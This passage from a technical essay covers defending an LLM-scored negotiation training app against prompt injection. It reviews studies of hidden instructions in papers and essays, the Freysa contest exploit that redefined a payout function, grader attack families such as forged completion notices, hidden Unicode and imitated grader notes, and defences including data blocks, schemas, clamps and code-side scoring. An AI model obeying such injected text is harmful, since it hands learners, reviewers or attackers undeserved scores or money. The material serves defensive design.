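Barach says openly that the zero doesn't predict how a real model would behave, but maintains that the ranking does carry over, with separation ahead of filtering. The ranking depends on the same assumption. Suppose a real model follows a share p of the commands when there is no defence, and a share q when they are inside a data block. Filters that stop five-sixths of the commands leave p/6 successful, so the data block is better only if

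q < p/6

The program sets p to 1 and q to 0, which fixes the result in advance. In the Michigan State grading study, the preventive instructions included markers around the student's answer, yet handwritten commands still succeeded more than a third as often as they did without the defence on both Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B, well above a sixth. The comparison is rough, because the attacks were different and the five-sixths figure depends on Barach's own mix of paraphrases and hiding places. With more paraphrases in plain view, the filters would have performed worse.

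It's therefore still unclear which defence stops more attacks on a real model. A developer can use both, however, since the cleaning and detection together take less than half a millisecond per résumé and the data block adds only about 55 tokens to the prompt.

### Hidden text in tests on real assistants

Experiments with real assistants give very different values for p. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, 2026) hid instructions in papers from two machine-learning conferences and had chatbots review them. Over 5,600 trials, ChatGPT followed the hidden instruction 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. Torrielli (*Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, 2025) explains that the group uploaded 100 papers through the ordinary web interfaces, as a reviewer would. Some instructions imitated internal notes, and others system settings with priority levels.

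Requests for a favourable review succeeded 93% of the time on ChatGPT and 86% on Gemini. Requests for a harsh one succeeded 53% of the time on ChatGPT and 79% on Gemini. Instructions at the beginning of a paper worked better than those at the end, by about 14 percentage points on ChatGPT and 10 on Gemini.

In July 2026 the group published a larger study in *Scientometrics*. According to Search Engine Journal, it covered 42,000 outputs, and hidden instructions to praise the paper, refuse the review or send the reviewer to a website each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both ChatGPT and Gemini. An instruction to put an invisible watermark in the review succeeded 94% of the time on ChatGPT and 88% on Gemini. These rates are mostly higher than those in the preprint, but the companies update their chatbots often, so the two studies may have tested different models.

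*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reports much more reassuring results. The study ran about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 professional ones. The models graded each paper from 0 to 10 on five criteria, with and without an injected demand for full marks. Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the injections raised scores by an average of only 2.6 percentage points. But on the professional papers, a long command at the beginning or in the middle raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 points. Injections raised the scores given by GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, by nearly 20 points on average.

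The results differ partly because the two groups measured different things. The Turin group counted reviews that followed the hidden instruction, while Wanjura and colleagues measured how far the score moved from the same paper's normal score. A chatbot might have praised many of the Turin papers anyway, so a 93% success rate for favourable reviews needn't mean that 93% of the reviews improved. This doesn't explain the results for the instruction to refuse, which succeeded 80% of the time on ChatGPT and 90% on Gemini in the preprint, because a chatbot wouldn't normally refuse to review a paper. The commands also differed. Wanjura and colleagues used simple demands, which a model may recognise more easily than a passage that imitates the document's own notes.

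Neither experiment compared the same documents with and without a data block, so neither provides a value for q. But they give developers a reason to detect injections in code. In the Wharton trials, the three newer models mentioned an injection only 1.4% of the time, even though they usually resisted it. A teacher who reads only the model's comments would rarely learn that a student had tried to cheat.

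### Training a model to respect the boundary

A data block should work better on a model trained to interpret the markers. Researchers have tried several ways of training models to do this.

*Structured queries*, or StruQ, put the developer's instructions and outside text in separate channels. The system reserves certain delimiter tokens for the developer, and fine-tuning (further training) teaches the model to follow instructions only in the developer's channel. In the app, a learner's message demanding points would be in the other channel, where the model has been trained not to follow instructions.

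*SecAlign* trains a model to prefer answers that carry out the developer's task over answers that obey an injected command. For a prompt that contains such a command, the training data include one answer of each kind.

An *instruction hierarchy* extends the idea to several levels of authority, so that a developer's rule takes priority over a user's request, which takes priority over a sentence in a document.

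*Separate embeddings* mark the difference between instructions and user text in the numbers that represent each token. Instructional segment embeddings (ISE) add information about the authority of the token's source, and ASIDE changes the model's architecture for the same purpose. The inseparability argument doesn't cover models that permanently label every token in this way, but the label alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the model still has to learn to use it.

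All four methods require access to the model's training, and separate embeddings also require a change to the model itself. Developers can do this with an open model, but those who use a company's model through an API have to rely on the training the company has already given it. Most small teams can therefore get trained separation only by choosing a model that already has it.

### The loss of legitimate content

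Training a model not to follow commands in user text can also make it overlook that text. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes resisting a command from ignoring its words. In one example, the model has to list the universities in a passage that contains an inserted question about which state Stanford University is in. If the model answers "California", it has followed the inserted question. If it lists Stanford, it has correctly treated the question as part of the passage. If it leaves Stanford out, it has ignored part of the passage.

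Most earlier tests would count the last two outcomes as equally secure. Hermon and colleagues compared them across 1,168 examples of counting, extraction, translation and editing. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, including DefensiveTokens, another defence for open models:

| Defence | Followed the inserted text | Ignored the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% |
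| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% |

Every defence made the model safer but also made it ignore more text. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens stopped the model from following nearly all the inserted questions. Among the cases where the undefended model had followed the question, the model with SecAlign handled 54% correctly and ignored the text in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, it handled 27% correctly and ignored the text in 60%.

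None of the 48 combinations of model, setting and defence did well at avoiding both following the inserted text and ignoring it. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided following the text in 85.2% of cases but ignored it in about a third. Gemini 3 Flash ignored it less often, in about a tenth of cases, but avoided following it in only 63.4%.

This loss can be reduced without giving up security. SecAlign's training rewards a model for not obeying injected text but doesn't reward it for keeping that text as data. Hermon and colleagues trained the 8B version further, ranking responses that handled the text correctly above those that omitted it, and those that omitted it above those that obeyed it. They then tested the model on editing, which they had left out of the training. The share of editing cases in which the model ignored the text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the share in which it obeyed the text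 stayed near 1%.

None of these tasks is scoring. Counting comes closest, since the answer is a number that depends on the content. In the counting task, the models followed the inserted question in 17.4% of cases on average. Across all the tasks, they followed plain questions 12% of the time, but 37% of the time when the question came after text that made the task look already complete. Code that deletes exact copies of the reserved markers wouldn't remove such text. Hermon and colleagues fixed every insertion in advance, so a user who adjusts the wording to a particular defence may well succeed more often than these rates.

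How much dropped text matters depends on the application, and Hermon and colleagues express this as a threshold. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of letting an attack through, and C_fid the cost of dropping an honest passage. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α × C_sec, and dropping it costs (1 − α) × C_fid. Dropping it is therefore better when

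α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

If the employer in the negotiation app considers a successful attack nine times as bad as ignoring an honest sentence, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Sales conversations are full of commands such as "sign by Friday", and far fewer than one in ten of them will be aimed at the scoring model, so the system should keep them. But it should ignore a sentence about how many points the message deserves, because a learner has almost no honest reason to write one to a customer.

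## Taking the score field out of the model's output

When a command gets past the data block, the damage depends on what the software does with the model's answer. In the negotiation app, an odd reply from the customer does little harm, but an inflated number in the points field can let a learner pass after barely negotiating.

When software acts on a field in the model's output, the developer has given the model a power. A model that fills in a points field can award points, and one that fills in a field for whether a deal has closed can close the deal. The developer can use a prompt instruction to tell the model how to use that power, or a structural defence to limit or remove it.

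### The Freysa contest

A public contest in November 2024 shows the risk of relying only on a prompt instruction to stop a model from doing something it has the power to do. An AI agent called Freysa held a prize pool, and players paid to send it messages that might persuade it to hand over the money. The Decoder reports that Freysa's designers had explicitly programmed it never to do so. However, it had a function, approveTransfer, that paid the money out.

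According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10 and the price rose by 0.78% with each later message. After 482 messages, a player won $47,316 by convincing the model that approveTransfer could authorise incoming money and then offering a $100 donation. The model called the function to accept the donation, and the prize went to the player.

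The rule covered paying money out, and the winning message had redefined the payout function as a way to take money in, so the winner didn't have to argue against the rule. The rising price didn't protect the pool either, since by that formula the 482nd message cost about $420, less than 1% of the prize. Freysa's designers had a reason to let the model call the function, since they wanted a game that somebody could win by persuasion, but a developer who wants a fair score doesn't have that reason.

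### Four ways to return a score

The app's developer could have the model write its score as ordinary text. For example, the judge prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tells the model to output only an integer from 0 to 9 and to treat an answer written to trick it as very poor. Software then has to find the number in the text. If the model adds a sentence, the result depends on the search rule. Code that takes the first number it finds would read "60 units is more than I need", a sentence in the customer's reply, as 60 points.

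The code also needs a rule for model outputs with no readable number. Braintrust's *LLM as Judge scorer limitations with custom scoring*, a help page for an evaluation product, suggests a fallback score for such errors. If the fallback is high, a learner can get a better score by making the model break the format.

An *output schema* is a fixed specification of the fields and values that the output may contain, usually in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The software reads the points from a named field and ignores numbers elsewhere, so it doesn't have to guess which number is the score. But if the field accepts any number, one manipulated turn can still return 60 and pass the learner.

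The developer can then *clamp* the number, which means that code moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit:

points = min(10, max(0, value returned))

If the model returns 60 on a ten-point scale, the code clamps it to 10. The code could instead reject the score and ask the model again. A 60 is clear evidence of a fault, so the code should at least record the original value before clamping it. Otherwise the result looks like an ordinary full mark.

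The last option is to have no score field. The model writes the customer's reply, and the scoring code records events and awards points for them.

| Design | What a controlled model can award in one turn | Turns needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Score read from free text | Any number the code can read | 1 |
| Numeric field in a schema | Any number | 1 |
| Numeric field clamped to 0–10 | Up to 10 points | 6 |
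| No score field | Nothing | The model can't award a pass |

The figure of six turns applies only to a learner who earns no points honestly. A learner who averages 5 points a turn finishes with 50, and has to inflate only two turns from 5 to 10 to reach the pass mark of 60. The clamp therefore gives the least protection against learners who are already close to passing.

### How constrained decoding enforces a schema

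A developer can describe the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce it through *constrained decoding*. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this. The provider's software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which token may come next. At each step, it blocks every token that would break those rules, and the model chooses from the rest.

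If π(z | h) is the model's probability of writing token z after the text h, the new probability is

q(z | h) = m(z) π(z | h) / Σ m(z′) π(z′ | h)

Here m(z) is 1 if the grammar permits the token and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all tokens, so the probabilities of the permitted ones again add up to 1.

Suppose a learner has manipulated the model into assigning a probability of 0.7 to a score of 60, 0.2 to 10 and 0.1 to 3, and that each number is a single token. A schema that caps the score at 10 rules out 60. The probability of 10 then rises to 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67, and that of 3 to about 0.33. The output is valid, but the manipulation still affects it, because the schema contains no information about what score the learner deserves.

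*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes this limit formally. Ideally, a system would choose the most useful of the valid answers. While the model writes, the system can check validity but usually can't measure usefulness, so most methods enforce the structure and otherwise try to stay close to the model's own probabilities. In scoring, this means the system can check that a score is valid but usually not that it is right. The same applies to a true-or-false field. If the model records whether the customer accepted an offer, "true" fits the schema even if the learner never made one.

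Schemas do prevent some errors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a judge model to score text from 0 to 100. Averaging over the next token's probabilities gives a correct score only if every score is a single token. This judge wrote its scores digit by digit, so that method would have read 85 as 8. The paper avoided this error by constraining the judge's answer to a schema.

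However, *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that companies differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, and according to *ExtractBench* each supports only part of the JSON schema standard, so a developer can't assume that a range limit takes effect. The app's schema could instead list the eleven integers from 0 to 10, as *Constrained Decoding* (2026) does with the possible answers for tasks where these are known. The scoring code should still check the value, because in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) some of the weaker models often broke the schema, although every model was supposed to support structured output.

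### The Carnegie Mellon Qatar notebook grader

Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, built and tested a grader for a machine-learning course at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar, where students submit notebooks that mix code, results, charts and written analysis. Before grading, the software normalises the student's text, removes forged markers and puts the text in a data block. The model then returns a score, feedback, a confidence level and a flag that asks for human review. A schema fixes the form of this output, and code clamps the score to the valid range.

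For the injection test, Hajizada and colleagues wrote one weak answer to each of three questions, and six manipulated versions of each answer, which makes 21 notebooks. The six families of attack were:

- a command to override the instructions
- a false message that grading was complete
- an imitation of a marked block that awards full marks
- a note that looked like an internal message to graders
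- hidden Unicode characters
- a self-evaluation that repeated the rubric's language

None of the six attacks raised the score gpt-4.1 gave on any question. With the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, all six raised the score on one question, by an average of 1 point out of 10. The answer to that question split its data at random, a mistake with time series, and left out a required average. No attack raised the score on the other two questions, and on one of them the attacks lowered it by an average of 0.83 points out of 8. Hajizada and colleagues suggest that some attacks drew attention to weaknesses in the answer.

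For gpt-4.1-mini, the attack success rate was 6 out of 18, or 33%, and every attack on one question worked. These successes can't be seen from the average score increase across the three questions, which was almost zero because the losses on one question cancelled the gains on another.

The evidence is limited, though. All six comparisons on the vulnerable question use the same unmanipulated notebook, so an unusually low grade for that notebook would make every attack look successful. The smaller model's grades also vary somewhat between runs. Because the test used all the defences together, it can't show how much the schema or the clamp contributed.

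This grader kept the score field in the model's output. Hajizada and colleagues call the result "a grading error rather than a compromised pipeline", since the manipulated grade was still valid and in range. That distinction matters for maintaining the software, but a student who gains an undeserved point has still succeeded. The model also controls the confidence level and the review flag. Instructors in the course review every score before releasing it and can start with the low-confidence ones, so a manipulated model that reports high confidence could cause an inflated score to be reviewed later.

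### The closest test of removal

No published experiment appears to have compared the same scoring system with and without a score field. The nearest evidence concerns payments. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models. People had written the attacks during a public contest, trying to make a simulated bank's AI agent send money to forbidden recipients. In one condition, the software carried out every transfer the model requested. In the other, code first checked the request against a written policy.

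Under policies that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the same model faced the same attack with and without the check in 68,970 cases. The models sent 105 payments to forbidden recipients without the check and none with it. They requested payments about equally often in both conditions, so the improvement came from the code and not from more cautious models.

In one group of 103 attempts, the attackers' messages contained a forged result from the bank's recipient-checking tool. When Uchibeke replayed these conversations in full, seven of the 14 models made a total of 111 forbidden payments. With the check in place, no forbidden payments went through, because the code compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation. Similarly, if code in the negotiation app looked up submitted offers, a learner's claim that the customer had already agreed would not affect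 the result.

Another policy granted no payment power, and the prompt told the model to try to pay anyway. The model made a payment in 5,362 of 22,320 runs without the check and in none of 20,109 runs with it. Uchibeke describes this zero as "structural rather than empirical", since a rule that denies every payment can't let one through. Removing a score field works for the same reason, because a missing field can't carry a score, and this doesn't need testing. Experiments are still needed to find out whether the model can affect the score in another way, and whether the points that code awards reflect the learner's skill.

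The payment figures have limits, partly because Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check. The models rarely failed even without it, and one contest session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments in the full data. Payments are also easier to check than scores, because a bank can list its approved recipients, but no list contains the score each learner deserves. In another 25,370 runs with the check, a payment to an approved recipient went through, and Uchibeke did not judge whether those payments were legitimate. A clamp has the same weakness, since it accepts any undeserved score within the range.

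### The negotiation app without a points field

Some teaching software already leaves grades out of the model's output. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a writing tutor in which one simulated reviewer returns four questions about a student's argument, along with excerpts from the text. The reviewer's output schema has no grade field, so manipulating this reviewer can produce odd questions but not a higher grade.

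The negotiation app does need a score, so the developer has to find events that code can record. Suppose the product costs the seller $800 and the customer will pay at most $1,000. The software could work as follows:

1. The learner talks to the customer and can submit a price through a form up to three times.
2. Code compares each price with the customer's limit and records whether the customer accepts.
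3. Code gives the model the decision, and the model writes a reply that fits it.
4. If the customer has accepted, code awards 100 × (price − 800) / 200 points, with a minimum of zero.

A learner who sells at $920 earns 60 points and passes. If the learner takes control of the model on the first turn, the customer may announce a deal at any price, but the software has no accepted offer on record, so the total stays at zero.

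The learner can still look for weaknesses in the rules. If offers were unlimited, the easiest approach would be to start high and lower the price gradually until the code accepted. Allowing only three offers makes this less effective, and changing the customer's maximum price each session stops learners from passing on the answer.

The model can also leak the answer. If the prompt contains the customer's limit, a learner can manipulate the model into revealing it, then submit exactly $1,000 and get 100 points, even though the code works correctly. Leaving the limit out of the prompt prevents this, but then the simulated customer can't give truthful hints to a learner who asks good questions. The developer could compromise by giving the model only the hints that any learner may have.

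### How the power can return

A developer can remove the points field and still leave the model in control of the score by another route. One general check is to replace the model with a short program that returns whatever the developer chooses. If a is a fixed list of the learner's actions, and m and m′ are any two sets of model outputs, then the app should satisfy

score(a, m) = score(a, m′)

The developer replays one session twice, once with the most favourable model outputs that the system accepts and once with the least favourable. If the totals differ, the model can still affect the score. This check won't find a leaked price limit, because a leak changes what the learner does, and the replay keeps the learner's actions fixed. To find possible leaks, the developer has to read the prompt and look for anything that would help a learner who saw it.

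*Tool calls* are the most direct route to the score. The developer might give the model a function that closes the deal, so that the customer can accept an offer in conversation. If a closed deal earns points, calling that function adds to the score, just as calling Freysa's function released a payout. The developer can check for this by listing every function the model can call and tracing how each one affects the total.

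A developer who wants the model to keep such functions can have code check each request. *Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes a game in which the model only proposes changes to the world. Code applies a change if it fits the schema, the character making it has permission, and it obeys the game's rules. The protection is only as good as those rules, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can never cover everything. In the app, a rule that a deal must match an offer submitted through the form would block an invented sale.

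*Tags* are short codes inside the reply, such as a marker for a closed deal. The software searches for them and removes them before it shows the text. A learner who gets the customer to repeat a tag triggers the event it marks. If the software searches the whole conversation, the learner can type the tag directly. The developer should find every place where code searches conversation text, and test each tag in both a learner's message and a customer's reply to see whether the score changes.

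*Status labels* can have the same power as scores, even though they contain no number. Some evaluation tools ask a judge model for a word such as "Good", which software then converts into points. A label can also decide what happens next. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated game master for a fantasy role-playing game, in which a judge model labels each player's action valid or invalid. The researchers tested four models against eleven kinds of manipulation, including false claims about the game and attempts to insert the label directly. The manipulation usually failed, though it succeeded far more often on Llama 3.3 than on Gemma 2. Even so, six of the nine experienced players who tried the game answered "yes" or "rather yes" when asked if the checks were easy to bypass.

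*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on a similar decision, whether a risky action needed a dice roll or simply succeeded. On average, the models wrongly granted success in 9.26% of the cases that needed a roll. GPT-5.4 did so for 8% of plainly worded actions and 43% of actions with a plausible but irrelevant reason attached.

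Commercial games have had the same problem. In *Where Winds Meet*, chatbot characters set tasks for players, and PCGamesN explains that the characters become friendly and occasionally send gifts once their tasks are completed. Kotaku reports that players could bypass some of these tasks by repeating the character's phrases back as questions. To audit a label, the developer changes only that label by hand and checks which rewards follow.

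Saved summaries can carry a manipulation into later turns. Long conversations don't fit easily into a prompt, so the game master in *CriticaLLM* writes a short summary whenever it produces text for the players, and the software includes these summaries in later prompts. If a learner in the negotiation app gets a false sale into a summary, later prompts will include it as part of the system's own record. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026) warns that in a game with several players, one hostile player can alter a character's state in ways that affect everyone who plays later in the session. To test the negotiation app, the developer can add an invented sale to a saved summary and check that the total doesn't change, which it won't if the scoring code reads only the recorded offers.

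Scores that the model announces in conversation don't affect the total, but they can still mislead people. Huang and colleagues note that their system checks changes to the game world but not the story text, and in one session a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other. A manipulated customer could similarly congratulate the learner on a perfect score, and a screenshot of that message might convince an employer. The app should show the real total outside the conversation, and the employer should get the result directly from the app's records. The developer can test this by making the model announce a pass and checking what the employer receives.

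### What goes unscored

Code can record a price, a date or the number of offers, but not whether the learner listened, explained the product clearly or treated the customer with respect. Under the rules above, a learner who insults the customer and sells at $950 earns 75 points, while one who handles a difficult conversation well and sells at $900 earns 50 and fails. Learners who understand the scoring may also stop practising anything that doesn't affect the price.

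More detailed forms would let code score some of the skills that a model would otherwise have to judge. For example, the learner could enter an estimate of the customer's budget before making an offer, and code could compare the estimate with the true figure. That would reward good questions. But every extra form makes the exercise less like a conversation, and no form can measure tone.

Scoring tone still requires a judgment from a person, the same model or a separate scoring call. Code can cap the points that a model's judgment adds. If the cap is J points, a learner with complete control of the model still needs 60 − J points from recorded events to pass. With J at 20, the learner has to earn 40 points from events. If the price formula is reduced proportionally, so that a sale at the customer's limit earns 80 points, this means selling for at least $900. With J at 60, a learner who manipulates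 the model can pass without ever making an offer.

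## Computing the score in code from separate criteria

The app still needs the scoring model to judge qualities such as listening and tone. If the developer asks for one number out of 40, a manipulated model can return 40, and the developer can't tell from that number what the learner did to earn it. The developer can instead ask the model several narrow questions and have the scoring code calculate the score from the answers.

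### From narrow questions to points

Suppose the app awards up to 60 points for the sale price and up to 40 for how the learner handled the conversation. The developer splits the 40 points into five criteria worth 8 points each, such as whether the learner asked about the customer's needs or answered an objection. After the session, the software works as follows:

1. The code sends the model the transcript and the criteria, without the weights or the pass mark.
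2. For each criterion, the model returns one of three labels ("not shown", "partly shown" or "clearly shown"), a turn number and the exact words it relies on.
3. The code checks that the learner wrote those words in that turn. If not, the criterion earns nothing.
4. The code converts the labels into 0, 4 or 8 points and adds them to the points for the price.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, describe a system called RULERS that scores essays and other texts in a similar way. A language model turns a human rubric into a checklist with rules about evidence. The software then freezes the checklist, stores a hash (a short fingerprint that reveals any later change) and uses the same version for every submission. The judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2, for absent, partly present or clearly present. If a trait such as organisation has n items with marks d₁ to dₙ,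 the code computes

μ = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / 2n

and converts μ to the trait's scale. Four items marked 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 4/8, or 0.5, which is the middle of the scale.

Some designs have the model score each criterion separately but still let it decide the total. An example in *How to Make LLM Output Consistent*, a developer's blog post, includes a separate field for the model's final score. A manipulated model could give low marks on every criterion and still return a final score of 10. To prevent this, the developer has to remove that field and add up the marks in code.

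The rule for unreadable answers needs extra care when the score has several parts. *SaaSBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build business software, drops an item from both the points earned and the points available if the judge's output is unreadable or the service is down. This is fair when the service fails, but in the app it could reward a learner who makes the model break the format. A learner with 40 points for the price and none for the conversation should finish with 40 out of 100. If the code drops all five judged criteria, which are worth 40 points, the score becomes 40 out of 60, or 67%, and the learner passes. The app should instead ask the model again and, if that fails, award nothing for those criteria or send the session to a person.

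### How many labels to use

With fewer labels, the model has fewer borderline cases to decide. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared model judges with human graders on reports by AI research agents, using macro F1, a measure of labelling accuracy that weights each label equally and has a maximum of 1. The judges scored 0.72–0.76 with two labels and 0.53–0.57 when a third label allowed partial credit. Some of that gap is expected, because two graders agree by chance more often when they have fewer labels.

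More levels can still work for broader ratings. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three rating scales and found that models' ratings matched people's most closely on a 0–5 scale in most cases. A manipulated model can pick the top label however many there are, so a developer can choose the number of labels for accuracy alone.

### What the citation check catches

The check catches words the model invented and customer's words it wrongly attributed to the learner. It also makes a disputed score quicker to review, because a person can go straight to the passage behind each label.

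Checking quotes in code gives much less protection once the learner controls the model. The model can then accurately quote any sentence the learner wrote and give it the top label. The code can confirm that the sentence is in the transcript, but not that it meets the criterion or that its claims are true. The check therefore doesn't reduce the number of points a fully manipulated model can award.

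For some criteria, no single passage can prove that the learner met them, such as never insulting the customer. The developer could instead deduct points whenever the model cites an insult, but a manipulated model can leave the insult out.

### The limit on a manipulated model

Let C be the points from code-checked criteria. The model judges m other criteria with weights w₁ to wₘ, and the code converts each label into a number s between 0 and 1. The final score is

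total = C + w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ

The model controls only the values of s. Even if it sets them all to 1, it can add no more than the sum of the weights, W, so

total ≤ C + W

A fully manipulated model can produce a pass if and only if C + W ≥ T, where T is the pass mark.

In the app, W is 40 and T is 60. A learner who sells for about $867 earns 20 of the 60 points for the price, so C is 20. If the conversation deserves 12 points, the correct total is 32. A manipulated model can raise it to 20 + 40 = 60, which is the pass mark, but a learner with 19 points for the price can reach at most 59.

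The developer can prevent this by requiring at least 30 code-checked points for a pass. The learner with 20 then fails, whatever the model returns. The developer could also use the split from the previous section, with 80 points for the price and 20 for the model's judgment. The same sale then earns 26.7 points (20 × 80/60), and the model can raise the total to at most 46.7.

| Design | Highest total after a sale at $867 | Result | Lowest price at which a manipulated model can produce a pass |
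|---|---|---|---|
| 60 code-checked, 40 judged | 60 | Pass | $867 |
| 60 and 40, with a minimum of 30 code-checked | 60 | Fail | $900 |
| 80 code-checked, 20 judged | 46.7 | Fail | $900 |

Under either change, a learner who controls the model still needs half of the points for the price, but the changes affect honest learners differently. Someone who sells at $900 and earns 32 of the 40 points for the conversation has 62 points and passes under the minimum rule. With the 80–20 weights, that learner gets 40 + 16 = 56 points and fails. Someone who sells at $940 but handles the conversation badly, earning 12 of 40, fails with 54 points under the original weights but passes with 62 under the new ones. The minimum is therefore better for an employer who cares about the conversation, although it fails a learner who sells at $890 and earns 36 points for an excellent conversation.

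*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains the weakness of a plain weighted sum in a related setting, where a language model is trained with rubric scores as rewards. An answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost points by meeting easier ones, and training encourages the model to write such answers. The paper proposes grouping criteria so that a group earns points only when all its criteria are met. A minimum on code-checked points works similarly, because points for conversation can't make up for a poor sale.

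The limit holds only if the model can't affect C, for instance by calling a function that closes the deal. The weights also have to be fixed in the code, because if the code multiplied the total by a bonus the model chose, the model could add more than W.

The limit is less useful without a pass mark. On a leaderboard, a manipulated model can move a learner past anyone whose total is less than C + W, so even a small W can change the order near the top.

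### Why separate calls don't multiply the protection

If a developer sends each of the five criteria to the model in its own call, the results will probably still be correlated, because every call contains the same learner's message and usually goes to the same model with similar instructions. Suppose a manipulative message has a 10% chance of getting the top label on any one criterion. Its chance of getting all five, and so the full 40 points, would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, if the results were independent, but 10% if a message that fools one call fools them all.

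The average gain is the same whether the calls fail independently or together. For a learner who deserves none of the judged points, it is 5 × 8 × 0.1 = 4 points. Correlation replaces frequent small gains with occasional large ones. The learner with 20 points for the price needs all 40 judged points to pass, so correlated failures greatly improve this learner's chances. A learner who is 8 points short needs only one false label and would do better with independent calls, which give a 41% chance of at least one.

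A single manipulation can raise several criteria together. In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) had 13 models review scientific papers on seven criteria, each worth up to 5 points. They hid 15 kinds of manipulation in tiny white type on the papers' last pages. The most effective one raised the average total from Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, by 13.95 points out of 35. Each criterion can rise by at most 5 points, so at least three must have risen. On the study's scale, an increase of that size would move a paper from 10 points, a reject, to about 24, a weak accept.

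Other models were much harder to manipulate. GPT-5's scores barely rose, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest average increase of the five commercial models, at 2.54 points. Each model returned all seven scores in a single answer, so the study doesn't measure how much separate calls would have reduced the correlation. It does show that dividing a score into criteria gives little protection when the model is easy to manipulate.

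Asking about each criterion separately may still make honest scores more accurate by reducing the halo effect, in which a strong impression of one quality raises a grader's marks for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that human graders show this effect, and researchers have found related effects in model judges.

### Panels of several models

A panel of different models should be harder to fool than repeated calls to one model, but the members often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority answer served as the correct one. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

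n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On a second set of items, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%.

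Other studies found similar correlations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Its panel outperformed every individual judge, unlike Kohli's.

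These figures describe mistakes made without an attack, and manipulation may spread between models more or less easily than those mistakes do. Maloyan and Namiot tested panels under attack. Depending on the kind of attack, the success rate was 33–48% against three models with the same architecture, 25–39% against three mixed models, 15–27% against five mixed models and 10–19% against seven. Attacks that worked on one open model worked on another 50–63% of the time, but on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus only 22–35% of the time.

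The reported improvement with panel size calls for some caution. The study lists only five models but reports panels of seven, and the models are now old. Its strongest attack succeeded against single judges about 56% of the time on average. At that rate, it would succeed against a majority of seven independent judges about 63% of the time, far more than the reported 19%. The difference may come from attacks aimed at one member of the panel, or from the study's requirement of 60% agreement for a panel decision.

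Voting helps only if most of the graders resist the manipulation, and a panel can do worse than a single model. When Li and colleagues used preventive instructions, fabricated examples still succeeded against a single grader 65% of the time on average. If the five graders' failures were independent, at least three would raise their scores in about 78% of cases. For handwritten commands, the same calculation gives about 41%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone failed only 3% of the time. Adding other models to a resistant one may therefore weaken the system.

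It's also hard to choose panel members that will resist every attack. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* tested ten judge models and found no family that was uniformly robust. If an attack works on every member, a panel can award the same W points as a single model, so the developer should set W as if only one model were judging.

### Agreement with human graders

Scoring by checklist would be a poor defence if it made scores much less accurate when no one was trying to manipulate them. Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with several other methods, including a single overall score and a plain checklist. They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

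RULERS adjusts its scores to the human scale using 200 examples that people have graded. To make the comparison fairer, Hong and colleagues applied the same kind of adjustment to the other methods. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Task | Single overall score | Plain checklist | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
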